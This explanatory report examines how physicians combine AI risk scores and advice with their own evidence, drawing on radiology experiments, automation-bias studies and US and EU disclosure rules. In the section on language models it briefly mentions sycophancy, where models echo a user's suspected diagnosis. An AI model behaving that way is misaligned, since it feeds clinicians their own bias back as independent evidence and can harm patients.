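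This standard also tends to date sepsis later than physicians would. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. An alert four hours before the patient meets the criteria is early by the standard, but a physician with the same information might have been treating the patient for three hours by then.

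### Images and typed questions

An image classifier's input is much easier to identify. If the software receives only a chest X-ray, the radiologist can examine the same X-ray and knows that the patient's history and blood tests did not affect the output. Her own reading of the X-ray may overlap heavily with the software's output, but she knows that the overlap is limited to what the image shows. The image can still reflect past decisions. An X-ray of a collapsed lung may show the drain that another physician inserted to treat it, and a classifier can learn to recognise the drain.

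An image classifier and a record-based score use different information, so a conflict between them can be informative. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a CT scan of the lung's blood vessels that an image model rates as high risk, while a model that relies on physicians' actions rates the patient as low risk. The low rating means, in effect, that the physicians saw nothing alarming. Either the image model has misread the scan or the physicians have missed a clot, and someone should look again.

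With a language model, the physician can usually reread the input, because she typed it, but it is harder for her to see how her own choices shaped it. For example, the positive blood test raised the probability of disease from 10% to 53%. A bedside finding that is four times as common in patients without the disease would lower it to 22% (odds of 10 to 36). If she leaves out that finding because it seems unimportant, even a perfect model can only return 53%. She may read this as confirmation of the diagnosis, although she left out the evidence against it.

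Her wording can also affect the model's answer. "Could this be sepsis?" suggests a diagnosis, unlike "What could explain these findings?" Language models tend to agree with views the user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy, so the answer to the first question may partly repeat her own suspicion, as it did after the blood culture. To get an opinion that depends as little as possible on hers, she should describe the findings, including those that count against her diagnosis, before she names it. Giving the model the same summary again doesn't produce a second independent opinion.

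Developers are also building language models into risk scores. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes SERA, a sepsis model that uses physicians' written notes, and COMPOSER-LLM, which adds predictors from a language model to the usual data. At the time of the review, hospitals had not deployed SERA, and COMPOSER-LLM was in an early pilot. Notes can contain evidence recorded nowhere else, but they also contain the physician's own suspicions, which may then affect the score.

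### What developers must disclose

The United States has proposed dropping its most direct rule on disclosing what goes into an AI's score. Hospitals need record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Under the current certification rules, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of this software must also describe the tool's "source attributes", which include its training data and inputs. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), the agency also calls these requirements the AI "model card".

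In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the source-attribute requirements. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC conceded on many other parts of the proposal but not on this one. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the requirements end when it takes effect on 28 December.

According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, part of ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. This is weak evidence that the information had no value, because it comes from the companies that had to produce it, and a hospital can use such a description when it chooses software even if its physicians never open it. But the description listed the model's inputs only in general and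 could not show a physician at the bedside which of them had raised her patient's score. A display that showed this would come closer to what she needs.

After December, hospitals that want the information will have to rely mainly on their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence agreements for this reason. Medical device law still gives some developers a reason to explain their software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a device if physicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. However, developers can forgo the exemption, and it does not cover software that analyses medical images.

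The European Union is moving towards more disclosure. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers of such devices will have to provide instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Developers will have to give the instructions to whoever deploys the system, usually the hospital, so a physician may learn what a score contains only if her hospital passes the information on.

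## Do physicians really count shared evidence twice?

The students who double counted in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment were guessing the contents of an imaginary container. The closest test on physicians comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, then estimated from the answers how the radiologists had combined the AI's evidence with their own. They conclude that radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and also wrongly treat it as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

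Agarwal and colleagues have revised their paper since first issuing it in 2023. The August 2026 version uses a different machine-learning method for one key estimate than the November 2025 revision, so figures quoted from earlier versions may not match those in the August 2026 version.

### How the experiment worked

The cases were 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input is the image, and it gives a probability for each finding on a list. The contextual information was the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

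Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the history added, with the AI's predictions added, and with both added. They used a slider to rate how probable each finding was and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers ran the experiment in three designs because each has a weakness that another avoids.

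| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | One, with 15 patients in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Four, one in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Two, first without the AI and then with it |

In design 1 each radiologist sees a patient only once, so she can't remember an earlier answer, but nobody can compare her readings of the same patient with and without AI. Design 2 allows that comparison, with a two-week "washout" between readings to give her time to forget the case. The washout seems to have worked, because an AI prediction from an earlier session did not shift her later readings towards it. In design 3 she reads the case before seeing the AI's prediction, so she can't be remembering it, but any effect of the AI on her second reading is mixed with the effect of looking again.

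Most participants came from companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. Those in design 2 worked for VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, but they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results.

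Before they started, participants read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for fifty example patients. They also had to answer quiz questions correctly, including one on whether the AI used the clinical history as well as the X-ray. They therefore knew exactly what information the AI had received, unlike a physician who gets an alert from a sepsis score.

The reference standard was the opinion of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience. They read all 324 cases with the clinical history and gave a probability for each finding, which counted as present if the average of the five was above 50%. The main analysis covers two findings. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood. Cardiomediastinal abnormality is an unusual appearance of the heart or the structures around it in the middle of the chest.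 On average, the panel judged each present in about 15% of patients.

### What the AI's predictions changed

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore added information to the AI's prediction, and most radiologists could have benefited a lot from its help.

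When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but they did not become more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues measure error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The clinical history cut the average error by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions.

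AI assistance looks slightly more helpful when the radiologists' probabilities are converted into yes-or-no diagnoses. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data for all 15 findings that had an AI prediction and found that the radiologists agreed with the panel 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so a radiologist can score highly by saying no to nearly everything. Agarwal and colleagues applied their own measure to the wider set of findings and again found no improvement.

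The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than those who did not when it gave a probability close to zero, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. Seeing the prediction also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been uncertain on their own and reduced it among those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

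Agarwal and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out perfect use of the advice. The pattern alone doesn't quite prove it, because their measure of error can rise when a physician's estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose a physician gives each patient in a group a 5% probability of having the finding, and 20% of them have it. Her average error is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.23. If the AI's score then leads her to say 20%, which is exactly right, her average error rises to 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.32.

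The radiologists also made more wrong decisions about follow-up when the AI's score was middling. But the typical radiologist's choices implied that she considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, so she may have deliberately accepted some extra false alarms. The researchers therefore had to estimate what a radiologist should have concluded from the middling scores to show that radiologists misused them.

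### The updating equation

Because a radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image, she should multiply her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's score among patients whose X-rays she would read the same way. Agarwal and colleagues write the multiplication in logarithms, which turns it into a sum, and give each part a weight:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(own odds)

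Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own assessment. A radiologist uses the advice perfectly if both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger.

A weight in this equation works as an exponent on the odds. If the AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a radiologist gives it a weight of 0.26, she multiplies her odds by 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

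She can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. In signal dependence neglect, she uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's score among all patients, as if her own reading of the X-ray made no difference to how often such a score occurs. Correlation neglect is a special case in which positively correlated sources lead her to overreact. With real images, signal dependence neglect can make her adjust her assessment too much, too little, or in the wrong direction.

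Estimating the weights requires readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI. Only designs 2 and 3 provide these, so the estimates come from 11,420 pairs by 68 radiologists. The radiologist's probability without the AI gives her own odds, and her probability with the AI gives the left side of the equation.

The likelihood ratio was harder to obtain. Agarwal and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's scores and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They then divided the predicted odds by the radiologist's own odds to get the likelihood ratio she should have used. To get the ratio she would use if she ignored the overlap, they predicted the verdict from the AI's score alone and divided those odds by the odds of the finding among all patients.

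This procedure assumes that a radiologist's unaided probabilities reflect all the information her reading shares with the AI's. If she notices a feature that also affects the AI's score, but her probabilities don't fully reflect it, the estimate of the overlap will be wrong. Radiologists also don't give exactly the same answer when they read the same X-ray twice. To correct for this, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to separate what the image shows from the variation in one radiologist's answers.

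### Testing the explanation against its rivals

Agarwal and colleagues compared three accounts of how radiologists use the AI's score. In the first, radiologists ignore the overlap. In the second, they allow for it but consider each finding separately. In the third, they allow for it and also use what they and the AI concluded about the patient's other findings, as a perfect reasoner would. The researchers estimated the two weights separately for each account.

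| How the radiologist treats overlap | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own assessment (d) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for it, using all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The misfit (the J-statistic) measures how strongly each account's leftover errors still depend on information that should be unrelated to them, so lower is better. The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than the other two, which a formal test rejects (p < 0.001). In all three accounts, radiologists give the AI less weight than their own assessment.

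The clearest sign that radiologists neglect the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own comes from cases where the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability in these cases reported higher probabilities on average than radiologists who did not. A perfect reasoner with the same information would have lowered them, and so would a radiologist who allowed for the overlap but gave the AI too little weight. Only the account that includes this neglect, called signal dependence neglect, reproduces the increase.

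As a further check, the researchers sorted the unaided readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap when she saw the AI's score. In 22.5% of cases, the likelihood ratio among all patients and the correct one pointed in opposite directions, so a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move away from the right answer.

| If she ignores overlap, she moves | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Predicted, ignoring overlap | Predicted, underweighting only | Predicted, perfect use |
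|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 | −0.085 |

When radiologists saw the AI's score, their error fell in the first row and rose in the other two. The account with signal dependence neglect correctly predicts the direction of all three changes. The account in which radiologists only underweight the AI predicts that error falls in every row, so it is wrong about the second and third.

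The predicted sizes of the changes match the observed ones much less well. In the middle row, the best-fitting account predicts almost no change, but the error rose by 0.032. Because the group in that row is so large, it contributes nearly two thirds of all the harm in the table. Ignoring the overlap therefore can't fully explain why the AI failed to help.

Some of the unexplained harm may come from how the cases were grouped, since the groups depend on the radiologist's unaided reading. A radiologist who confidently and correctly rules out a finding will sometimes be less confident when she reads the same X-ray again a few weeks later, and her error will rise even if the AI had no effect on her. The same problem affects the result that the AI harms radiologists who were confident on their own. It doesn't affect the result for middling AI scores, because the AI gives an X-ray the same score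 every time.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of being sued might explain the pattern. A radiologist worried about liability might raise her probability when the AI's is higher than hers but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. On average, however, radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and those were also the cases where it helped them most.

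### Why a low weight does not cure the error

Double counting can still harm the judgement of a radiologist who gives the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserves. In the model of Kong and colleagues, giving the AI less weight offsets some of the damage on average. But a lower weight can't help when she moves her assessment in the wrong direction.

Suppose 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so a suspicious reading has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability from 20% to 50%. The AI then gives the same X-ray a middling score. Overall, 26% of patients with the disease and 16% of those without it get such a score, so it looks like mild evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

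Among patients with suspicious readings, however, a middling score is evidence against disease. The AI gives most of the diseased patients in this group a high score and only 20% a middling one. But it gives 60% of the healthy patients a middling score, because they have a harmless shadow that looks somewhat like the disease. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 20 divided by 60, or one third. The counts for 1,000 patients are as follows.

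| Radiologist's reading | AI's score | With disease | Without disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Middling | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Suspicious | Any other | 128 | 64 | 67% |
| Not suspicious | Middling | 20 | 32 | 38% |
| Not suspicious | Any other | 20 | 608 | 3% |

The radiologist should lower her estimate from 50% to 25%. If she ignores the dependence and gives the AI's evidence full weight, she raises it to 62%. She has counted the shadow twice, because it both made her suspicious and kept the AI's score from being low. With a weight of 0.26, she still raises her estimate, to 53%. Any positive weight puts her above 50%, further from the right answer than if she had never seen the score.

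Ignoring the dependence also makes her underestimate the probability of disease when she found the X-ray unremarkable. She then puts that probability at about 6% before seeing the AI's score. A middling score should raise it to 38%, because few X-rays that look normal to her get such a score. If she uses the likelihood ratio of 1.6, she raises it only to 9% when she gives the AI full weight, and by even less when she underweights it.

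Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI advice can't make a radiologist's decisions worse if she uses the correct likelihood ratio, gives her own assessment full weight and errs only by underweighting the AI. Her estimate always moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if the AI changes her decision, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's too. If she ignores the dependence between her own reading and the AI's score, the advice will make her decisions worse for some combinations of the two, whatever positive weights she uses.

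The patients with the positive blood test show how much this depends on the case. The AI has already used the test in its figures, which are 69% for those with the pattern in their old records and 39% for those without it. Suppose a physician ignores this and uses the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists.

| AI's figure (correct answer) | Physician's own figure | Ignoring overlap, full weights | Ignoring overlap, weights of 0.26 and 0.88 |
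|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 53% | 96% | 71% |
| 39% | 53% | 86% | 63% |

Her two mistakes almost cancel for patients with the pattern, so she ends up close to the right answer by luck. But she raises her estimate by ten points for patients without it, when she should lower it. A researcher who looked only at the first group would conclude that she uses the AI well.

### How secure the finding is

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment (publicly recorded their plans in advance) but not the test of the three accounts, so they could have tried several tests and reported the most favourable. However, their plan did include the wider set of findings with AI predictions, and the account with signal dependence neglect also fits best there, with the same weight of 0.26 on the AI. It fits best again under a different statistical method, and for the radiologist's overall judgement of whether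 the X-ray is abnormal.

It is less certain that radiologists underweight the AI in particular. The estimate of 0.26 is correct only if the probabilities they enter on the slider are accurate, but a radiologist who says 90% may be right only 70% of the time. When the researchers replaced each unaided probability with the frequency at which the panel actually found disease, signal dependence neglect still fit best, but its weights changed to 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own assessment. Radiologists then seem to underreact to all the evidence about equally. In the example with the middling score, a weight of 0.60 would move the radiologist from 50% to 57%, so her error grows if she underweights the AI less.

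The three accounts also don't cover every possibility, because they assume that for any one finding, radiologists either ignore the overlap completely or allow for it fully. Many may partly allow for it, or some may ignore it and others not, as the students did. The best-fitting account describes the group's average behaviour, and the estimated weights varied between radiologists.

The test also does not show what the radiologists were thinking. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's scores mean, and Agarwal and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The radiologists knew that the AI had read the same image, and they had seen fifty examples of its output. But nobody told them how often the AI gives a middling score to a healthy patient whose X-ray looks suspicious to a radiologist. Even a careful radiologist could not have worked out the right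 answer without that figure.

The reference standard is another problem. The researchers used a panel of five experts because many chest findings have no definitive test. But for more than a quarter of the panel's verdicts on the two main findings, the experts' average estimate was not clearly different from 50%, so classifying those findings as present or absent was partly arbitrary.

Some results depend heavily on the choice of standard. When Agarwal and colleagues judged the AI against the consensus of the other participants, who had the clinical history but no AI, it beat only 43% of radiologists instead of 78%, and its predictions slightly increased the radiologists' error. When the researchers used the panel's average probability without rounding it to 0 or 1, the predictions slightly reduced that error. The harm from middling scores is more robust, as the researchers report the same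 general pattern under each of these standards and when they include only patients on whom the panel gave a clear judgement.

The AI is also old, and a more accurate image classifier would probably give fewer middling scores and more of the confident ones that helped radiologists. But radiologists would then lose more by giving its scores too little weight. The AI gave few patients in the experiment a probability of disease above 80%, so the experiment shows little about how radiologists respond to such high scores.

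### Beyond chest X-rays

No independent team appears to have repeated this test with other physicians. Martin reanalysed the same data, but to find out which radiologists gain from AI. The online quiz that Kong and colleagues analysed gives some evidence that people also underweight AI advice outside radiology. The estimated weight on the AI was 0.285, close to the radiologists' 0.26, although the two models define the weight somewhat differently. The quiz could not show whether people double count, so the evidence that physicians do comes from one dataset, with some support from laboratory experiments with students.

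Underweighting may also fade with experience. Participants in the radiology experiment used an unfamiliar AI for a few dozen to about 120 readings, whereas a hospital radiologist may use the same one for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

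These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the radiologists got better at telling good flags from bad ones. If they gave the AI more weight but still ignored the overlap, they would have made larger errors whenever it misled them. In the worked example, the estimate after a middling score rises from 53% to 62% as the weight goes from 0.26 to 1.

Physicians who use risk scores seem at least as likely to ignore overlap as these radiologists, because they often don't know what a score already includes. But the amount of overlap, and the harm from ignoring it, will vary between scores. The radiologists' weights of 0.26 and 0.88 can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of AI.

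It is less clear whether physicians count shared evidence twice when the advice comes from a language model. CheXpert returns only a probability, whereas a language model can list the findings behind its answer. If the list includes a blood test the physician has already considered, she may recognise the overlap, or she may find the repetition persuasive. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusions apply to generative AI, including the conclusion that most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the AI alone.

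## When do physicians abandon a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one?

The AI that had both the blood test and the old records put the patient's probability of disease at 69%. Suppose the physician has also examined the patient and found a sign that the AI was never told about. The sign is five times as common in people without the disease as in people with it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.2. If it is conditionally independent of the other two findings, she should multiply the AI's odds of 20 to 9 by 0.2, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

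A physician who adopts the AI's estimate of 69% ignores what she learned at the bedside. Of the 696 patients with a positive test and the pattern in their records, 480 (69%) have the disease and 216 do not. If the sign she saw at the bedside occurs in 10% of the ill patients and 50% of the healthy ones, 156 patients have it, and only 48 of those are ill. Using the 69% estimate, she would expect about 108 of the 156 to be ill.

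The physician should give the AI's advice some weight, because it draws on a pattern in old records that she didn't know about. From the blood test and the clinical sign alone, she would put the probability of disease at 18% (odds of 2 to 9), and the advice should raise her estimate to 31%. If she treats patients only when the probability is above 50%, she would decide not to treat at either figure. She would change that decision only if she moved most of the way to the AI's estimate.

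### Why following wrong advice is not always a mistake

Automation bias means giving the AI's advice too much weight. Researchers can't observe it directly, so many deliberately give physicians some wrong advice and count how often the physicians follow it. A good AI makes few errors of its own, so without these deliberate errors researchers would have to collect thousands of cases.

The physician does not know which advice is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases she would be right in 750 and the AI in 900, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 300 cases, and the AI is right in 225 of them. If nothing about a case tells her who is right, her best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time. She then abandons 75 correct judgements and corrects 225 wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the 75 would see a physician who always follows wrong advice, even though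 she could not have done better with the information she had.

Planting errors in the advice changes this calculation. If researchers plant enough that the AI is right in only 700 of the 1,000 cases, the physician and the AI disagree on 400, and the AI is right in 175 of those. She should now keep her own answer when they disagree, but she would need to know about the planted errors to realize this, and researchers usually don't tell her. These experiments therefore measure how much wrong advice can sway a physician who has reason to think the AI is good. To show that she reasoned badly, researchers also need evidence that she overlooked something in the case that should have made her doubt the advice.

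### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each one, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the system look trustworthy. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

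| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help that radiologists got from the right ones. Some of the wrong ratings may have made no difference to a patient's care, since neighbouring categories on the scale can lead to the same next step. Still, even the very experienced group, who had worked as radiologists for 15 years or more according to Health Imaging, got most of these mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the AI was not real and a large number of its suggestions were wrong.

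An AI's real errors can have a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers assessed a set of mammograms without a commercial AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (10 cancers) alone and 39% (between 5 and 6) with the AI.

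The AI's false alarms did not have the same harmful effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% with the AI. This may be because each mark came with a score, and a score of 35% may have reassured a reader who was already suspicious. In one healthy case, the AI marked three regions, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%, and the number of readers who thought the woman needed further tests fell from six without the AI to two with it.

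It is less clear that the readers were unreasonable to trust the AI when it found nothing. Of the 20 negative suggestions in the test set, 14 were wrong. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so almost every negative suggestion is right. Readers who expected the same accuracy in the experiment would have trusted the negative suggestions too readily.

The eye-tracking results fit this only loosely. With the AI, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often on the cancers it had missed (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it). Each rest was also 0.02 seconds shorter in one group of cases, but AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, whereas the team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for the false alarms.

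### Whether explanations expose the error

Physicians might catch more of the AI's mistakes if they could see how it reached its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed patients from short written cases, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the patient's medical image the AI had relied on.

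An ordinary AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased models built by the researchers lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, although they sometimes showed that the AI was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Because the clinicians had a clue that should have warned them, this result is better evidence of a real error in judgement than the mammography figures are.

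Some explanations make physicians more likely to agree with an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Care to Explain?* (2024), by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A "local" explanation was a box around the suspicious part of a chest X-ray, while a "global" one was a set of similar images from earlier patients. Each physician read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the results.

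| | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row is too small to show that either kind of explanation protects physicians better. But physicians who saw a box agreed with the AI faster, even when it was wrong. A box marks where to look, which may make physicians less inclined to search the rest of the image. Written explanations can also encourage agreement. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

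*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, reports a more hopeful result. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted the suggestion by one category in 30% of cases.

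In each of the two AI sessions, six radiologists each read 60 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, giving 360 such readings per session. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding, and in the other half she made a first assessment before seeing it.

| When the radiologist saw the wrong suggestion | Misled without a heatmap | Misled with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
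| Before her own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After her own first assessment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The second row measures abandoned judgements more directly, because it includes only radiologists who first chose the right category and then abandoned it. The 180 readings presumably include some where the radiologist's first assessment was already wrong, so she must have abandoned somewhat more than a third of her correct assessments.

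Heatmaps cut these errors by about half, but the study's design may exaggerate their benefit in two ways. The heatmap session came last, when the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice. The AI's mistakes were also artificial, because the researchers created them by changing the category it suggested. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered AI, it would often have contradicted the suggestion beside it, whereas the heatmap for a genuine mistake would match the suggestion. The statistical models also show a smaller effect than the raw counts. When the AI's suggestion came first, heatmaps reduced the odds of an error by 44% according to the models and 62% according to the counts.

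### Wrong answers from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having a choice about consulting a language model protects AI-trained physicians from adopting its errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

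Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of them. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with errors.

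These averages cover all six cases, so they dilute the effect. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice on those three, which accounts for part of the gap. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how many physicians would have been right on their own.

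*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up from June 2026, repeated the procedure with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The trial tested a remedy for automation bias, so both groups received the planted errors. It therefore does not show how much the errors worsened the physicians' diagnoses.

Researchers can tell that a physician abandoned a correct judgement only if they recorded it before the AI gave its advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. They used CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then has a language model answer with links to its sources. Any wrong answers were CORA's own errors. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, saw CORA's answer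 and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 110 wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on how they had judged the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
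| CORA right, physician wrong at first: she adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: she kept her own | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But in the minority of cases where a source appeared to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer 15 times out of 23.

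Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, and the physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. Being half persuaded by a wrong answer may therefore have led a physician to judge its source more generously. The numbers are also small, and the questions came from examination-style collections, so the physicians were not seeing real patients.

### When the AI displaces the patient's history

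In most of these experiments, the physician and the AI had much the same information. With the patient who has the bedside sign, however, the physician knows something the AI does not. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, studies this situation. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to an AI's predictions and to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers measured how closely each assessment agreed with a fully informed benchmark and how much the history helped in each case.

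Without the AI, the patient's history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. When they saw both the history and the AI's prediction, their assessments moved further from the benchmark in those same cases. This would make sense if they were relying on the AI, because its prediction is based on the image alone and can lead them away from the right answer when the history contradicts it.

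Even a physician who reasoned perfectly would gain less from the patient's history once she had the AI, because there would be less error left for the history to remove. In the precision model of Amin and colleagues, her expected squared error is 1 divided by the total precision of her evidence. Suppose her starting estimate and the image together have a precision of 2, and the history adds 1. The history then cuts her error from 1/2 to 1/3, a reduction of about 0.167. If the AI extracts more information from the image and raises that precision from 2 to 3, the history still adds 1 but cuts her error only from 1/3 to 1/4, a reduction of about 0.083.

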